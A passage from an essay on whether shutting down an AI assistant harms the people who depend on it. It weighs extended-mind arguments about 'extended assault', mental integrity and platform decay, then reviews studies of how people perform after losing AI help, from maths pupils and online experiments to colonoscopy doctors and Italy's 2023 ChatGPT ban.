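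The argument about harm is persuasive, because the device gives Harbisson his only perception of colour and he would be much worse off if it misled him. His case gives weaker support to the claim about assault, because pulling at something fixed to a man's skull is force against his body on any theory of the mind. If someone instead scrambled the device by radio from another city, Harbisson would lose just as much, but many people would hesitate to call it an assault.

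The law already treats interference with things closely connected to the body, such as clothes, as interference with the person, under a doctrine called "extended personality". Chatterjee (2026), in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, argues that the doctrine should also cover objects that are integrated with our thinking as glasses are with our bodies. Unlawfully damaging such an object would then be akin to battery or false imprisonment, and using the information in it without permission would be akin to coercion or compelled speech. The proposed change concerns acts that are already unlawful, so it would not apply to a company that lawfully closes a service.

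Carter and Palermos find some encouragement in *Riley v. California*, a 2014 US Supreme Court case. Police had stopped David Riley for a traffic violation, arrested him, and searched his phone without a warrant, finding incriminating evidence. American police could already search objects within an arrested person's reach without a warrant, but not the inside of the person's body or their private thoughts. The court ruled unanimously that phones needed stronger protection than other objects in a pocket. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy".

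Carter and Palermos say that the ruling doesn't make damage to a phone an assault and that no precedent for that exists, but they see the ruling as a shift in legal thinking about devices. The shift is smaller than the remark about anatomy suggests, because the ruling restricts what the police may read and doesn't entitle anybody to a phone that keeps working. Justice Samuel Alito emphasised that a phone holds more information than anyone could have carried on paper, which is a reason to protect its owner's privacy whether or not the phone is part of the owner's mind.

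### *Cyborg Rights* and its critics

*Cyborg Rights* (Palermos, 2025) describes two other rights alongside freedom from extended assault. A right to extended mental privacy would protect devices that hold part of someone's memory or beliefs, since hacking one could amount to reading part of a mind. A right to extended mental integrity would protect those devices' contents from being changed. Until now, people have mostly had to influence someone's thinking through what that person saw or heard, which left some chance to resist. Someone with access to an extended mind could delete or rewrite its contents directly.

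The right to mental integrity fits the loss of an AI assistant better than assault does. If a company deletes Teresa's notes, she can't remember Friday's address, even though no one has struck her, and nothing she could have thought or said would have prevented the loss. However, Palermos describes this as a right against interference, and a company might say that it has stopped storing her notes rather than interfered with them.

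The book also links faculties to persons. Capriati (2026) reports in *Review of Cyborg Rights* that Palermos now says that if artefacts extend minds, "they also extend persons". Palermos also allows that Otto's notes may not be beliefs, because beliefs constantly adjust to one another and the notes do not. On Palermos's view, Otto's mind would still extend, because the process of storing and retrieving information extends. This makes the injury a loss of the ability to remember rather than of separate beliefs. Otto would suffer it even if his notebook were safe in a locked drawer, and Teresa would suffer it even if her notes survived on a server she couldn't reach.

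Capriati thinks Palermos treats thoughts and stored data as more alike than they are. Most of us would find mind-reading far more disturbing than a search of our phones. Capriati suggests that we value our thoughts partly because they never fit perfectly into words, while the contents of a phone are already text, pictures or sound and can move unchanged to another device. He also asks whether we are prepared to attach the same legal consequences to altering the data someone's mind relies on as to manipulating their mind through torture.

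In one of Capriati's examples, a climber is at the top of a mountain on an intensely cold night. She has a hazy memory of the way down and an exact record of it on her phone. Capriati asks which she would rather lose. He means to show that stored data can be more useful than a thought without having the same kind of value. That is a fair point about privacy, where the worry is that someone else will see what is private, but usefulness matters a great deal when the worry is loss. The climber may need the phone more than the memory, and she could die if someone took it. His remark about torture is right, but torture is terrible largely because of the pain and terror, and a painless deletion that crippled someone's memory would still be a serious harm.

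In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) argues that Carter and Palermos face a dilemma. If "extended assault" is just a name for damaging an extended part, the name has no moral significance. If they think the name makes the act worse, they assume that the right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage, and he argues that it does not. He also argues that the extended mind is too unreliable a basis for legal protection, and that Carter and Palermos's account of extension counts too many things as part of the mind.

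Ordinary cases show that the dilemma is a strong one. An unwanted shove is an assault and burning down a family's home is property damage, yet almost anyone would rather be shoved. To judge how badly the hacker treated the owner of the customised laptop, we need to know what the owner can no longer do and for how long, and we can't learn either from the word "assault". Still, the value of the property isn't always a good measure of the loss. If Teresa's provider refunded the unused weeks of her subscription, she would have her money back for those weeks but still wouldn't know where she was due at noon.

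In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos acknowledges that counting damage to certain devices as assault is "highly contentious" and that more work is needed on how to decide which devices are part of a person.

### When a service gets worse

Hackers and thieves do the damage in most of these examples. Ardoline and Lenzo come closer to the case of an AI provider, because they write about companies that damage their own products. They call this "platform decay", and the writer Cory Doctorow calls it "enshittification". A platform attracts people with a good and usually free service, sells advertisers access to them, and, once the competition has gone, makes the service worse to earn more from it.

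Ardoline and Lenzo argue that people think with the help of large platforms, which are either parts of their minds or scaffolds for them. When a platform gets worse at what people depend on it for, the thinking it supports gets worse too, so a company that degrades its platform damages its users' cognition. They compare this with tearing pages out of Otto's notebook. They adopt Levy's strong principle and conclude that, if it holds, the harm is at least analogous to a minor concussion for most of the platforms' billions of users. They say the argument still works if readers accept only the weak principle, but the harm is less severe.

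They distinguish two ways users suffer. A feature that people relied on may get worse or disappear, which harms them even if the company gains no new hold over them. The service may also become "hostile scaffolding", a term borrowed from Timms and Spurrett for a scaffold that changes a task to serve someone else at the user's expense. Google's advertisements are hostile in this sense because they send people where the advertisers want them to go. They also argue that platforms full of distractions do moral harm by weakening people's ability to pay attention, on which many virtues depend.

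A retired assistant could harm Teresa only in the first of these ways, because it can no longer mislead or distract her. A gradual decline that she doesn't notice might be worse for her than a closure, since after a closure she at least knows that she needs another way to keep track of her bookings.

The comparison with concussion assumes a lot. A concussion can affect almost everything a person does, whereas a worse search engine affects only what she does with the search engine. Ardoline and Lenzo cite research on attention and memory, but they don't measure what users lose when a platform declines. A person can also think as well as ever with poorer information. If a newspaper sacks its best reporters, its readers will know less about the world, but we wouldn't usually say that the owner has injured their minds. The argument is most convincing for people who relied on the service for a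 particular task, such as remembering where things are, and can no longer do that task well with or without it.

Ardoline and Lenzo also argue that the decay is intentional, because corporate decision-makers deliberately choose these changes, even though nobody sets out to cause brain damage. If it were unintentional, they add, it would still be negligence, like leaving Otto's notebook out in the rain. The comparison with the rain is more useful than the claim about intention because it explains how a company could be at fault without wanting to harm anyone. The claim about intention shows only that the company meant to change its product, just as a builder who starts drilling at seven in the morning means to drill but doesn't aim to wake the neighbours, even if he knows he will.

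### From assault to retirement

In all of Carter and Palermos's cases, someone attacks somebody else's device. A provider that retires a model switches off its own software, on machines it owns or rents. It usually does this to save money or to free computing power for a newer model. It doesn't aim to leave Teresa unable to plan, and it would be happy for every user to switch models without trouble.

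The lack of a hostile aim doesn't rule out assault, because English law also recognises reckless assault, in which the attacker takes an unjustified risk of a result he doesn't want. A provider that knew many users depended on an assistant for their memory couldn't claim to be surprised by their difficulties. The requirement of force is a bigger obstacle. Carter and Palermos include force in their opening description of assault but leave it out of their first premise, which mentions only intentional harm. Without it, the premise is far too broad. A man who torments a colleague with lies until she breaks down has done something vile and intentionally harmed her mental faculties, but he hasn't used force against her.

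Carter and Palermos cite *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968) for their description of assault. A driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The judges agreed that a mere failure to act can't be an assault, and the majority upheld his conviction only because they regarded keeping the car on the foot as a continuing act. Retiring a model looks more like a failure to act. Someone at the company has to turn the model off, but the effect on Teresa is that her requests go unanswered. Deleting her notes is harder to describe as a failure to act, because the company destroys something she put there.

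The cases also differ in consent. The owners of the two laptops never agreed to the malware, while Teresa probably accepted terms that let the provider end the service. Those terms gave her reason to expect the closure, though it would be a stretch to say that by clicking a button she agreed to lose part of her memory. The laptop owners had no such reason to expect an attack.

A provider's ownership of a device may affect whether switching it off wrongs the user, but it doesn't change what the user loses. Stronge is uneasy about such ownership and asks what it means to pay a monthly rent for access to part of one's own mind. Suppose Harbisson had leased his device and the company switched it off remotely when the lease ran out. The company would own the device and might have every right to end the lease, and nobody would have touched him, but he would still stop hearing colours.

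Carter and Palermos suggest that if online accounts are part of who we are, the companies holding them should have stronger legal responsibilities. They mainly have in mind protecting accounts from hackers and from governments seeking access. Their argument doesn't establish a duty to run Teresa's account for as long as she wants it, which is much harder to justify than a duty to keep intruders out.

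Retiring an AI system, then, is not an assault on its users, and calling it one would let providers deny the assault without mentioning the loss. But people can suffer brain injuries without being assaulted, as in road accidents or from the side effects of a medicine. If Teresa's assistant was part of how she remembered, the closure may have damaged her ability to remember in a similar way. The damage alone does not determine whether the closure harmed her or only ended a benefit that the provider was free to end.

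People who have no good alternative to an external aid may have the most at stake. Carter and Palermos mention Thomas Dixon, whose memory for the events of his life was severely impaired after a car hit him, and who used Twitter as a substitute. If Twitter had closed his account under its ordinary rules, he would have had no case for assault, but he would have been less able to remember his past.

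## Does the harm depend on the mind being extended?

Extended and embedded theorists agree about which abilities Teresa lost and disagree only about whether the assistant was part of her mind. If the harm depended on the answer, nobody could say whether the closure harmed her until philosophers settled a dispute that began in 1998. Some philosophers have tried to reason in the opposite direction, using moral considerations to choose between the theories.

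### Choosing a theory for moral reasons

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza propose adopting whichever of the two views has better moral consequences. They favour the extended view, which they consider more inclusive because it allows for many ways of living well, and more progressive because it is open to positive change in new directions.

One of their arguments concerns the protection of people who depend on devices. It assumes that full moral status, the strongest claim to moral consideration, belongs to individuals with sophisticated mental capacities. Someone who remembers and reasons well only with a device might lack that status if we count only what her brain can do. If we count the device as part of her mind, she has those capacities and therefore the protection of full moral status.

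Guido Cassinadri objects that the argument depends entirely on its assumption about moral status. Without that assumption, a person with severe memory loss has full moral status whether or not she owns a device. The assumption also means that the extended view protects only people who have a suitable device, leaving out everyone else with the same impairment. Even more strangely, if a company withdrew the device, the user would lose some of her moral status along with her memory, so her claim to protection would be weakest when she most needed help.

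Cassinadri finds the same fault in three of their other arguments. In his view, a theory about where the mind ends has no moral content, so moral conclusions always come from some further assumption. He also thinks we can have the moral benefits of the extended view without its claim about what minds are made of, by judging cases as if we didn't know which parts of a person's thinking were living tissue. An embedded theorist could also judge Teresa's case this way, asking what the assistant did for her without discounting the answer just because the assistant was software.

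In a short reply, Farina and Lavazza maintained that there are moral reasons to prefer the extended view and that it is more inclusive and progressive than the embedded view. To refute Cassinadri's main objection, they would need a case in which the extended view protects someone whom an embedded theorist with the same moral principles would not. Such a case is hard to find, because the embedded theorist can always argue for protecting people on the basis of what they would lose.

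The method is also odd. It would be better for everyone if dementia didn't damage memory, but that gives us no reason to believe that it doesn't. Defenders might answer that some philosophers assess concepts of race and gender partly by whether they help to fight injustice, and that concepts of disability should be assessed the same way. This may be a good reason to choose our words carefully, but it can't show that closing Teresa's account damaged her mind.

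### Credit for thinking with a tool

Caroline King and Karina Vold defend the extended view by considering how we judge people with learning disabilities. In King's example, a student called Dana plans and makes decisions with a graphic organiser, a diagram for setting out ideas. King argues that if thinking happens only in the brain, Dana gets no credit for what the organiser does, and the more it helps her, the less capable we must call her. King thinks this is wrong because such tools help people do more, and she fears that it marginalises students like Dana. If the organiser is part of Dana's mind, it makes her more capable.

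Robert Clowes makes a similar argument about everyone who stores memories on devices. He says that on the embedded view we seem to lose knowledge to our tools and end up diminished, whereas on the extended view the tools become part of us.

Cassinadri and Marco Fasoli reply that both arguments assume it is better to do a task alone than with help. They call this view of agency ableist, meaning that it treats disability as a lesser condition. The arguments first treat dependence as a defect and then move the boundary of the mind so that disabled people no longer count as dependent. But everyone's independence has depended on support from other people as well as from tools.

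The charge may be too harsh on King, who says she is exploring which theory best fits certain moral claims, not defending the claims. Still, if people think less of Dana because she uses an organiser, they should stop, and they don't need a theory of where her mind ends to do that.

Cassinadri and Fasoli add two more students with the same disability. Ava hands all her planning and decisions to ChatGPT. Emma refuses help, works extremely hard and gets poor results. If we count Dana and Ava simply as two extended minds that complete the same task, we miss that Dana has to arrange, update and interpret her material while Ava follows advice. We would also struggle to explain why using a calculator in a long multiplication test is cheating when using pen and paper isn't. Emma does the most thinking unaided, but she misjudges what she needs. Pilots and surgeons who read from checklists rely less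 on memory than colleagues who don't, and they are less likely to leave something out.

How much credit people deserve for work done with a tool is separate from how much they would lose without it. Ava may deserve less credit than Dana but could still suffer more if her tool disappeared, because she has had less practice at planning. Cassinadri and Fasoli also warn that calling a mind extended can hide a deficit that schools and welfare services need to know about. An official who believed Dana's organiser had ended her disability might see no reason to make sure she kept the organiser.

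### The case without metaphysics

On a deflationary view, the moral importance of losing an aid depends on how much the person relies on it, how much worse her life is without it, and how hard it is to replace. We can find out all three without deciding where her mind ends.

Heinrichs supports this position by arguing that an aid gets its moral value from the person who uses it. Otto's notebook matters because Otto matters, and he would matter just as much if he had never owned one. This is true even if the notebook is part of his mind.

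Having a role in someone's thinking doesn't give a thing much value either. A baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball appears to move in a straight line. The ball guides him from moment to moment, but nobody thinks it deserves the protection we give to the parts of his brain that track it.

For Heinrichs, the harm depends mostly on whether a replacement for the aid currently exists, because losing an irreplaceable aid often means losing an ability. He imagines a person with one natural inner ear and, on the other side, a hearing implant fitted early in life that doctors could not replace later. Damage to either would harm that person equally. Taking a blind man's cane is a serious wrong today, but it might matter little if he could have artificial retinas.

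Heinrichs ranks Otto's notebook below the implant because Otto could use photographs or tattoos instead. This seems to overlook that a substitute wouldn't contain his notes. Teresa could sign up for another assistant in minutes and still spend weeks phoning customers to reconstruct her bookings.

Heinrichs also shows that a moral argument may mention the theory of extended minds without depending much on it. Andrew Fenton and Sheri Alpert argued that society should provide brain-computer interfaces, which let people control devices with brain signals, to people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. They drew on the extended mind, but their main reason was that the interfaces would give these patients more control over their lives, which is a good reason on any theory of the mind. Heinrichs warns against using such theories as "mere window-dressing".

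Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) defend a version of the deflationary position that deals directly with AI. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* criticises rules and product designs that discourage people from treating chatbots as human-like. Some people, including many who are neurodivergent, report that they think especially well in long conversations with an AI. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that resetting or cutting off those conversations can infringe cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own mental processes without interference. They don't think we need to settle whether the AI is part of the user's mind, because even if it is only a scaffold, systematically disrupting it while someone is using it to reason "demands justification proportionate to what it severs".

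On this principle, a company needs little reason to end a chat about film trivia, but a much better one to cut off someone's main way of working through problems. Bye and Kuhlmann object that the companies imposing such limits also decide whether the limits count as interference with thinking, although users often have the best evidence. They are right about the conflict of interest, but users can also misjudge their own reliance, either by feeling lost without a chatbot when they can do perfectly well, or by feeling fine when they remember much less than they used to.

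The principle also applies very broadly. Under it, a library that closes on Mondays owes its readers a reason, even if only a modest one, because the closure disrupts their thinking. And because the principle concerns interference, it applies more easily to a company that wipes a conversation halfway through than to one that gives a year's notice of closure.

### What extension would add

If Teresa's assistant was part of her mind, the company may have wronged her directly by removing it, even if it ran on a computer she never owned. Someone who wrecked her van, by contrast, would wrong her by damaging her property.

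If minds extend beyond the brain, stronger rights might apply. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) examine a right that protects people's minds from interference without their consent. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for everyone's "physical and mental integrity" but doesn't define mental integrity, and most defenders of the right seem to assume that the mind is inside the brain. Tesink and colleagues work out what would follow if minds did extend, without arguing that they do. In that case, tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook could violate his mental integrity just as chemically altering Inga's memory of it would violate hers.

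They count it as clear interference when someone intentionally alters another person's mental states by altering whatever physically realises them. Tearing the page fits this description better than retiring a model, since the provider doesn't intend to alter anyone's mental states.

A company would also find it harder to justify removing the system. A refund can usually settle a broken contract, but we wouldn't accept one for an unwanted change to someone's brain. Clowes and colleagues quote Vold and José Hernández-Orallo, who write that if AI tools become part of the mind, manufacturers must not update or discontinue them without informed consent.

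Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to rely on it. The company then redesigns the app to help millions and can no longer afford to maintain the prototype. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences might accept the loss to the early users for the sake of the millions, while someone who thinks it always wrong to interfere with a part of a person's mind would forbid the change. The choice between extended and embedded cognition matters only to the second person, since the first counts what the early users lose on either theory. But an absolute ban on such interference would be too strict, because it could stop a company from fixing a security flaw if the repair disrupted users' habits, and leaving the flaw might wrong them too.

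The extended view has drawbacks for users too. In another of their examples, Janet, a recruiter, relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. The developer seems to be mainly to blame if the system is an outside aid, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions look like her own.

The law offers more grounds for a claim when the aid is inside the body. In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) use both internal and external theories of the mind to analyse the case of patient R, who received a brain-computer interface in a research trial and had it removed against her wishes. The removal disrupted her sense of agency and of who she was. According to *Consent in flux*, they conclude that because she lost part of her extended mind, the removal violated her rights to mental integrity and to psychological continuity, the second of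 which protects a person's sense of self over time. The same paper reports a more cautious view from the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, who thinks existing rights could address many of the concerns behind proposals for new ones.

Bublitz's view is plausible for patient R, because unwanted surgery on her head raises a serious question about her rights over her body. Teresa can't appeal to those rights, since nobody touched her. The extended view would therefore add more to Teresa's case than to patient R's, although a service on a distant computer is less plausibly part of anyone's mind than an implant is.

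### Two users of one app

Suppose Ruth and Samir have the same memory impairment and use the same reminder app. Each consults it dozens of times a day and never doubts it. Ruth types in her own appointments, while Samir's daughter types in his, and he doesn't see them until the app reminds him. If all four of Clark and Chalmers's original conditions must be met, including the tentative one about past endorsement, Ruth's entries count as her beliefs but Samir's don't count as his. The company closes the app without warning, and they both miss a hospital appointment.

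It would be strange to say that the closure harmed Ruth more than it harmed Samir, since they relied on the app equally, lost the same ability and will find it equally hard to replace. It would be even stranger to demand a better reason for closing her account than for closing his.

A defender of extended cognition might drop the past-endorsement condition, so that both users count as extended. But other conditions face the same difficulty. Some, such as regular use and easy access, matter morally because they help determine how much a person relies on a tool. If a condition makes no difference to what people lose, we can imagine another pair of users who differ only in whether they meet it, and their losses will again be equal.

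A better reply is that people can be wronged without being harmed. Someone who secretly corrected a false belief in Inga's brain might do her a favour and still wrong her by interfering with her mind. If Ruth's entries are part of her mind, an employee who secretly corrects a misspelled street name in them may wrong her in the same way, while Samir would have a weaker complaint. So the extended view could make the most moral difference when the user loses nothing.

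Ruth and Samir complain that since the app closed, they can no longer keep track of their appointments. To judge how badly the closure harmed them, we would need to know which appointments they missed, how well they managed without the app and how long they took to find a working replacement.

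## What abilities do people lose when AI help stops?

Suppose Teresa took 40 minutes to write a letter to a supplier before she used an AI assistant, and five minutes once she had one. The morning after the assistant is shut down, the same kind of letter takes her three hours. A month later it takes an hour, and it stays at an hour. Three different things have happened to her, though she might describe them all as getting worse at writing letters.

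She has lost help that saved her 35 minutes a letter, since each letter took 40 minutes before she had the assistant and five with it. Losing any useful tool has this effect, even on someone whose own abilities haven't changed. She also needs time to readjust. On the first morning she spends an extra two hours hunting for old letters and wondering how to begin, but this delay disappears as she settles into a new routine. The remaining 20 minutes are due to deskilling, which *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines as the atrophy, through sustained disuse, of a skill that someone previously had.

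Teresa may also have missed some learning. If she had kept writing her own letters, practice might have cut her time to 30 minutes. She would then be slower than she could have been, even if she had lost no skill.

To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to test how people perform without AI before they start using it, as soon as they lose it, and some time later. They would also need to compare these people with similar people who never had it. Most studies do only part of this.

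### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school for *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. The school places most pupils in classrooms at random, and the researchers gave each classroom one of three kinds of help during practice. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third group had a version of GPT-4 that was given the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but not answers.

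On a scale from 0 to 1, the textbook group averaged 0.28 in practice and 0.32 in the exam. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 0.137, or 48%, and lowered exam marks by 0.054, or 17%. Its users therefore went from about 0.42 with the chatbot to about 0.27 without it. Most of that 0.15 fall came from losing the chatbot's help, so it greatly overstates the harm the chatbot did. The 0.054 is a better measure of that harm because it compares the users with schoolmates who sat the same exam.

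That harm is missed learning. The exam covered what the pupils had just practised, and the results give no evidence that they knew less maths than in September. The harm was also avoidable. The version that gave hints raised practice marks by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as the textbook group.

The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. If people often misjudge how much they have learned, users' reports will be a poor guide to how they would manage without an assistant.

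Because each exam came straight after the practice, the experiment can't show how long the disadvantage lasted. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could do for them, and this had a lasting negative effect on their performance in later supervised tests. Nobody assigned these students to use AI or go without it, so the analysis is weaker evidence about causes than the Turkish experiment, but it suggests that the effects of missed learning can last beyond a single lesson.

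### Losing the AI in the middle of a task

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a sudden shutdown. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments, let some of them use GPT-5, and then took it away without warning.

In the first experiment, people did 12 fraction problems, some with AI and some without, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had just lost the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The AI group may therefore have included more people who were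 weak at fractions.

The second experiment fixed this flaw by testing everyone before introducing the AI. It also gave the comparison group worked solutions beside the problems and then removed them, so that both groups saw their screens change. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points, with 71% for people who had lost the AI and 77% for the comparison group, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others.

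In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. Their success rate fell by 11 percentage points between the opening test and the final problems, while the comparison group's rose by one point. People who had asked for hints did about as well at the end as people without AI.

People who copied answers probably fell below their own earlier scores because they had less practice before the final problems and were less willing to struggle with them. Deskilling is a less likely explanation, since adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect that speed, and working alone feels harder than before. That feeling might pass within the hour, but the researchers tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or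 days. Their results may therefore combine missed learning with difficulty readjusting to working without AI.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at the beginning and end of the study. In between, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point, and so a little of their bonus, to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. From the beginning to the end of the study, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group with no AI, 1.66 in the group where help was expensive, and 1.32 in the group where it was cheap.

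On average, every group improved. People with cheap help seem to have learned less, although the evidence is weak because the difference passed only a lenient statistical test. At the end they were as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help. The time people spent reasoning before they asked for help predicted their improvement better than the number of times they asked.

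Wu and colleagues also used people's performance in the middle of the study to predict how they would do alone. The predictions were too high for those who had used AI. A provider that sees its users doing excellent work with an assistant therefore can't infer how well they would do without one.

### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of people losing AI help and one of the hardest to interpret. Its 54 participants wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

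During the four-month study, ChatGPT users had trouble quoting their own essays accurately. Those who stopped using it for the final session showed weaker connections between brain regions in two frequency ranges, which the researchers took as a sign of lower engagement. The researchers thought that what they called "cognitive debt" was building up.

People who rely on a tool for weeks and then lose it are much more like Teresa than people who use one for 15 minutes are. But the study's final session had only 18 participants, split between people giving up ChatGPT and people starting to use it. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a design of this kind needs about 159 people. They add that the final session repeated essay topics from earlier ones, and that no group wrote about a familiar topic with its usual tool, so practice could have affected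 the results. They also found that the paper contradicts itself about which of the two groups quoted their essays more accurately.

Even without these problems, weaker connections would not show that anyone had become worse at writing. Stanković and colleagues point out that they might reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. A simpler explanation for the trouble with quoting is that people don't easily remember sentences they didn't write. In *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study can't show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term.

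### Learning that outlasts the help

Some people do better without AI after using it than if they had never used it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT. All the students then took a test without it, and those who had been allowed ChatGPT scored 6.3 percentage points higher. About a week later, they were still ahead by about the same margin relative to the spread of scores.

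Students who had been allowed ChatGPT also broke the test rules more often, which may have raised their scores a little. A more interesting explanation is that 44% of them asked it to explain difficult ideas, while only 16% asked it to draft their answers. The hints in the Turkish school and the independent reasoning in the puzzle study fit the same pattern. Teresa may now write better letters than she did two years ago if she read her assistant's drafts closely and argued with them, but probably not if she sent them off unread.

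*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper on using AI to check claims, reviews several of these experiments and concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. It also describes a study lasting several weeks in which people were more accurate while they had AI help. Their accuracy before they received help in each session showed no detectable improvement, and their accuracy on new claims just after using AI declined from week to week. That decline is a reason for concern about regular use, but a test taken just after using AI can't show whether a skill has been lost or is only temporarily weaker.

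### Doctors on days without AI

Most of these experiments involved students or people doing unfamiliar puzzles. To find deskilling, researchers have to study people who were already good at something. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience.

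In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done afterwards on days when it was off. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

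This is the strongest sign of deskilling in any of these studies, because it compares experienced doctors with their own earlier work. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, and other conditions also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022. The clinics then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and saw a somewhat different mix of patients. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers couldn't adjust for everything. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

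The results from days with AI are another reason for doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also lower than the rate before AI arrived, although chance could explain the difference. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. If it helped these doctors as much, they should have done better than before. Either something else was lowering detection that winter, or the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on.

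Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. That would be a change in effort, and their skill might be intact. Sam Gilbert, a psychologist quoted in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026), makes a similar distinction when he says that maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people can still do it. A doctor who expects the AI back tomorrow may also behave differently from one who knows it has gone for good. The clinics never withdrew the system during the study, so nobody knows whether detection would have recovered.

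*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on work by Okumura and colleagues, describes a "reassuring signal" about doctors who use AI in colonoscopy, so it is too early to say that AI usually deskills them. But even a temporary loss of skill can do permanent harm, because a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses may later develop cancer.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. This let economists compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

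*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) examined how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers on GitHub. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian users became less likely to publish a release (a packaged version of their software), but they quickly returned to their previous level. Total activity among users who belonged to an organisation showed no systematic change. This looks like a few days of readjustment, though some programmers may have recovered by getting round the ban rather than by learning to work without ChatGPT.

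*Beyond Code* (2025) found a longer effect among users who had joined GitHub recently. Their output fell by 15.2% during the ban and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after it ended, while more established users showed no significant change. Because ChatGPT was available again by then, the loss of help can't explain why output stayed low, and deskilling is unlikely to. Perhaps the interruption disrupted how they worked, or some of them never went back to using ChatGPT.

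But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied the same ban, found that less experienced users briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced users slowed down on routine tasks. Both papers measured experience by the age of a user's GitHub account, which is a rough measure because a veteran programmer may have joined the site late. Because their results differ so much, the two studies can't settle whether beginners lose more than experts when an assistant is removed.

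The ban is also a poor guide to the effects of a closure today, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months and few people had probably built their working lives around it. Most programmers could still do their jobs as they had the previous autumn. An outage at a major provider now would affect people who have relied on AI for years, but if it lasted only a few hours, it could show only the loss of help and the start of readjustment.

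The studies also differ in how long they followed people and in what they compared them with.

| Study | Tested without AI beforehand? | Comparison | Last measurement | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | No, but the researchers had the previous year's grades | Classes with textbooks only | The exam at the end of each session | Loss of help and missed learning |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, in the second and third experiments | People without AI | Minutes after losing AI | Missed learning and readjustment, mixed together |
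| Wu and colleagues | Yes | People without AI | Soon after losing AI, in the same sitting | Missed learning, or a fall below the starting level |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | No, for those who began with ChatGPT | People who began without it | One session after the switch | A difference on the day, with no way to tell its cause |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes, with a short quiz | Students without AI | About a week later | Gains or losses in learning that last a week |
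| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes, for three months | The same doctors' earlier work | About three months after AI arrived | A fall below the earlier level, but not its cause or duration |
| *Beyond Code* | No, since the earlier records include work with ChatGPT | Programmers outside Italy | Four weeks after the ban ended | Loss of help and readjustment |

### People who rely on an assistant to remember and plan

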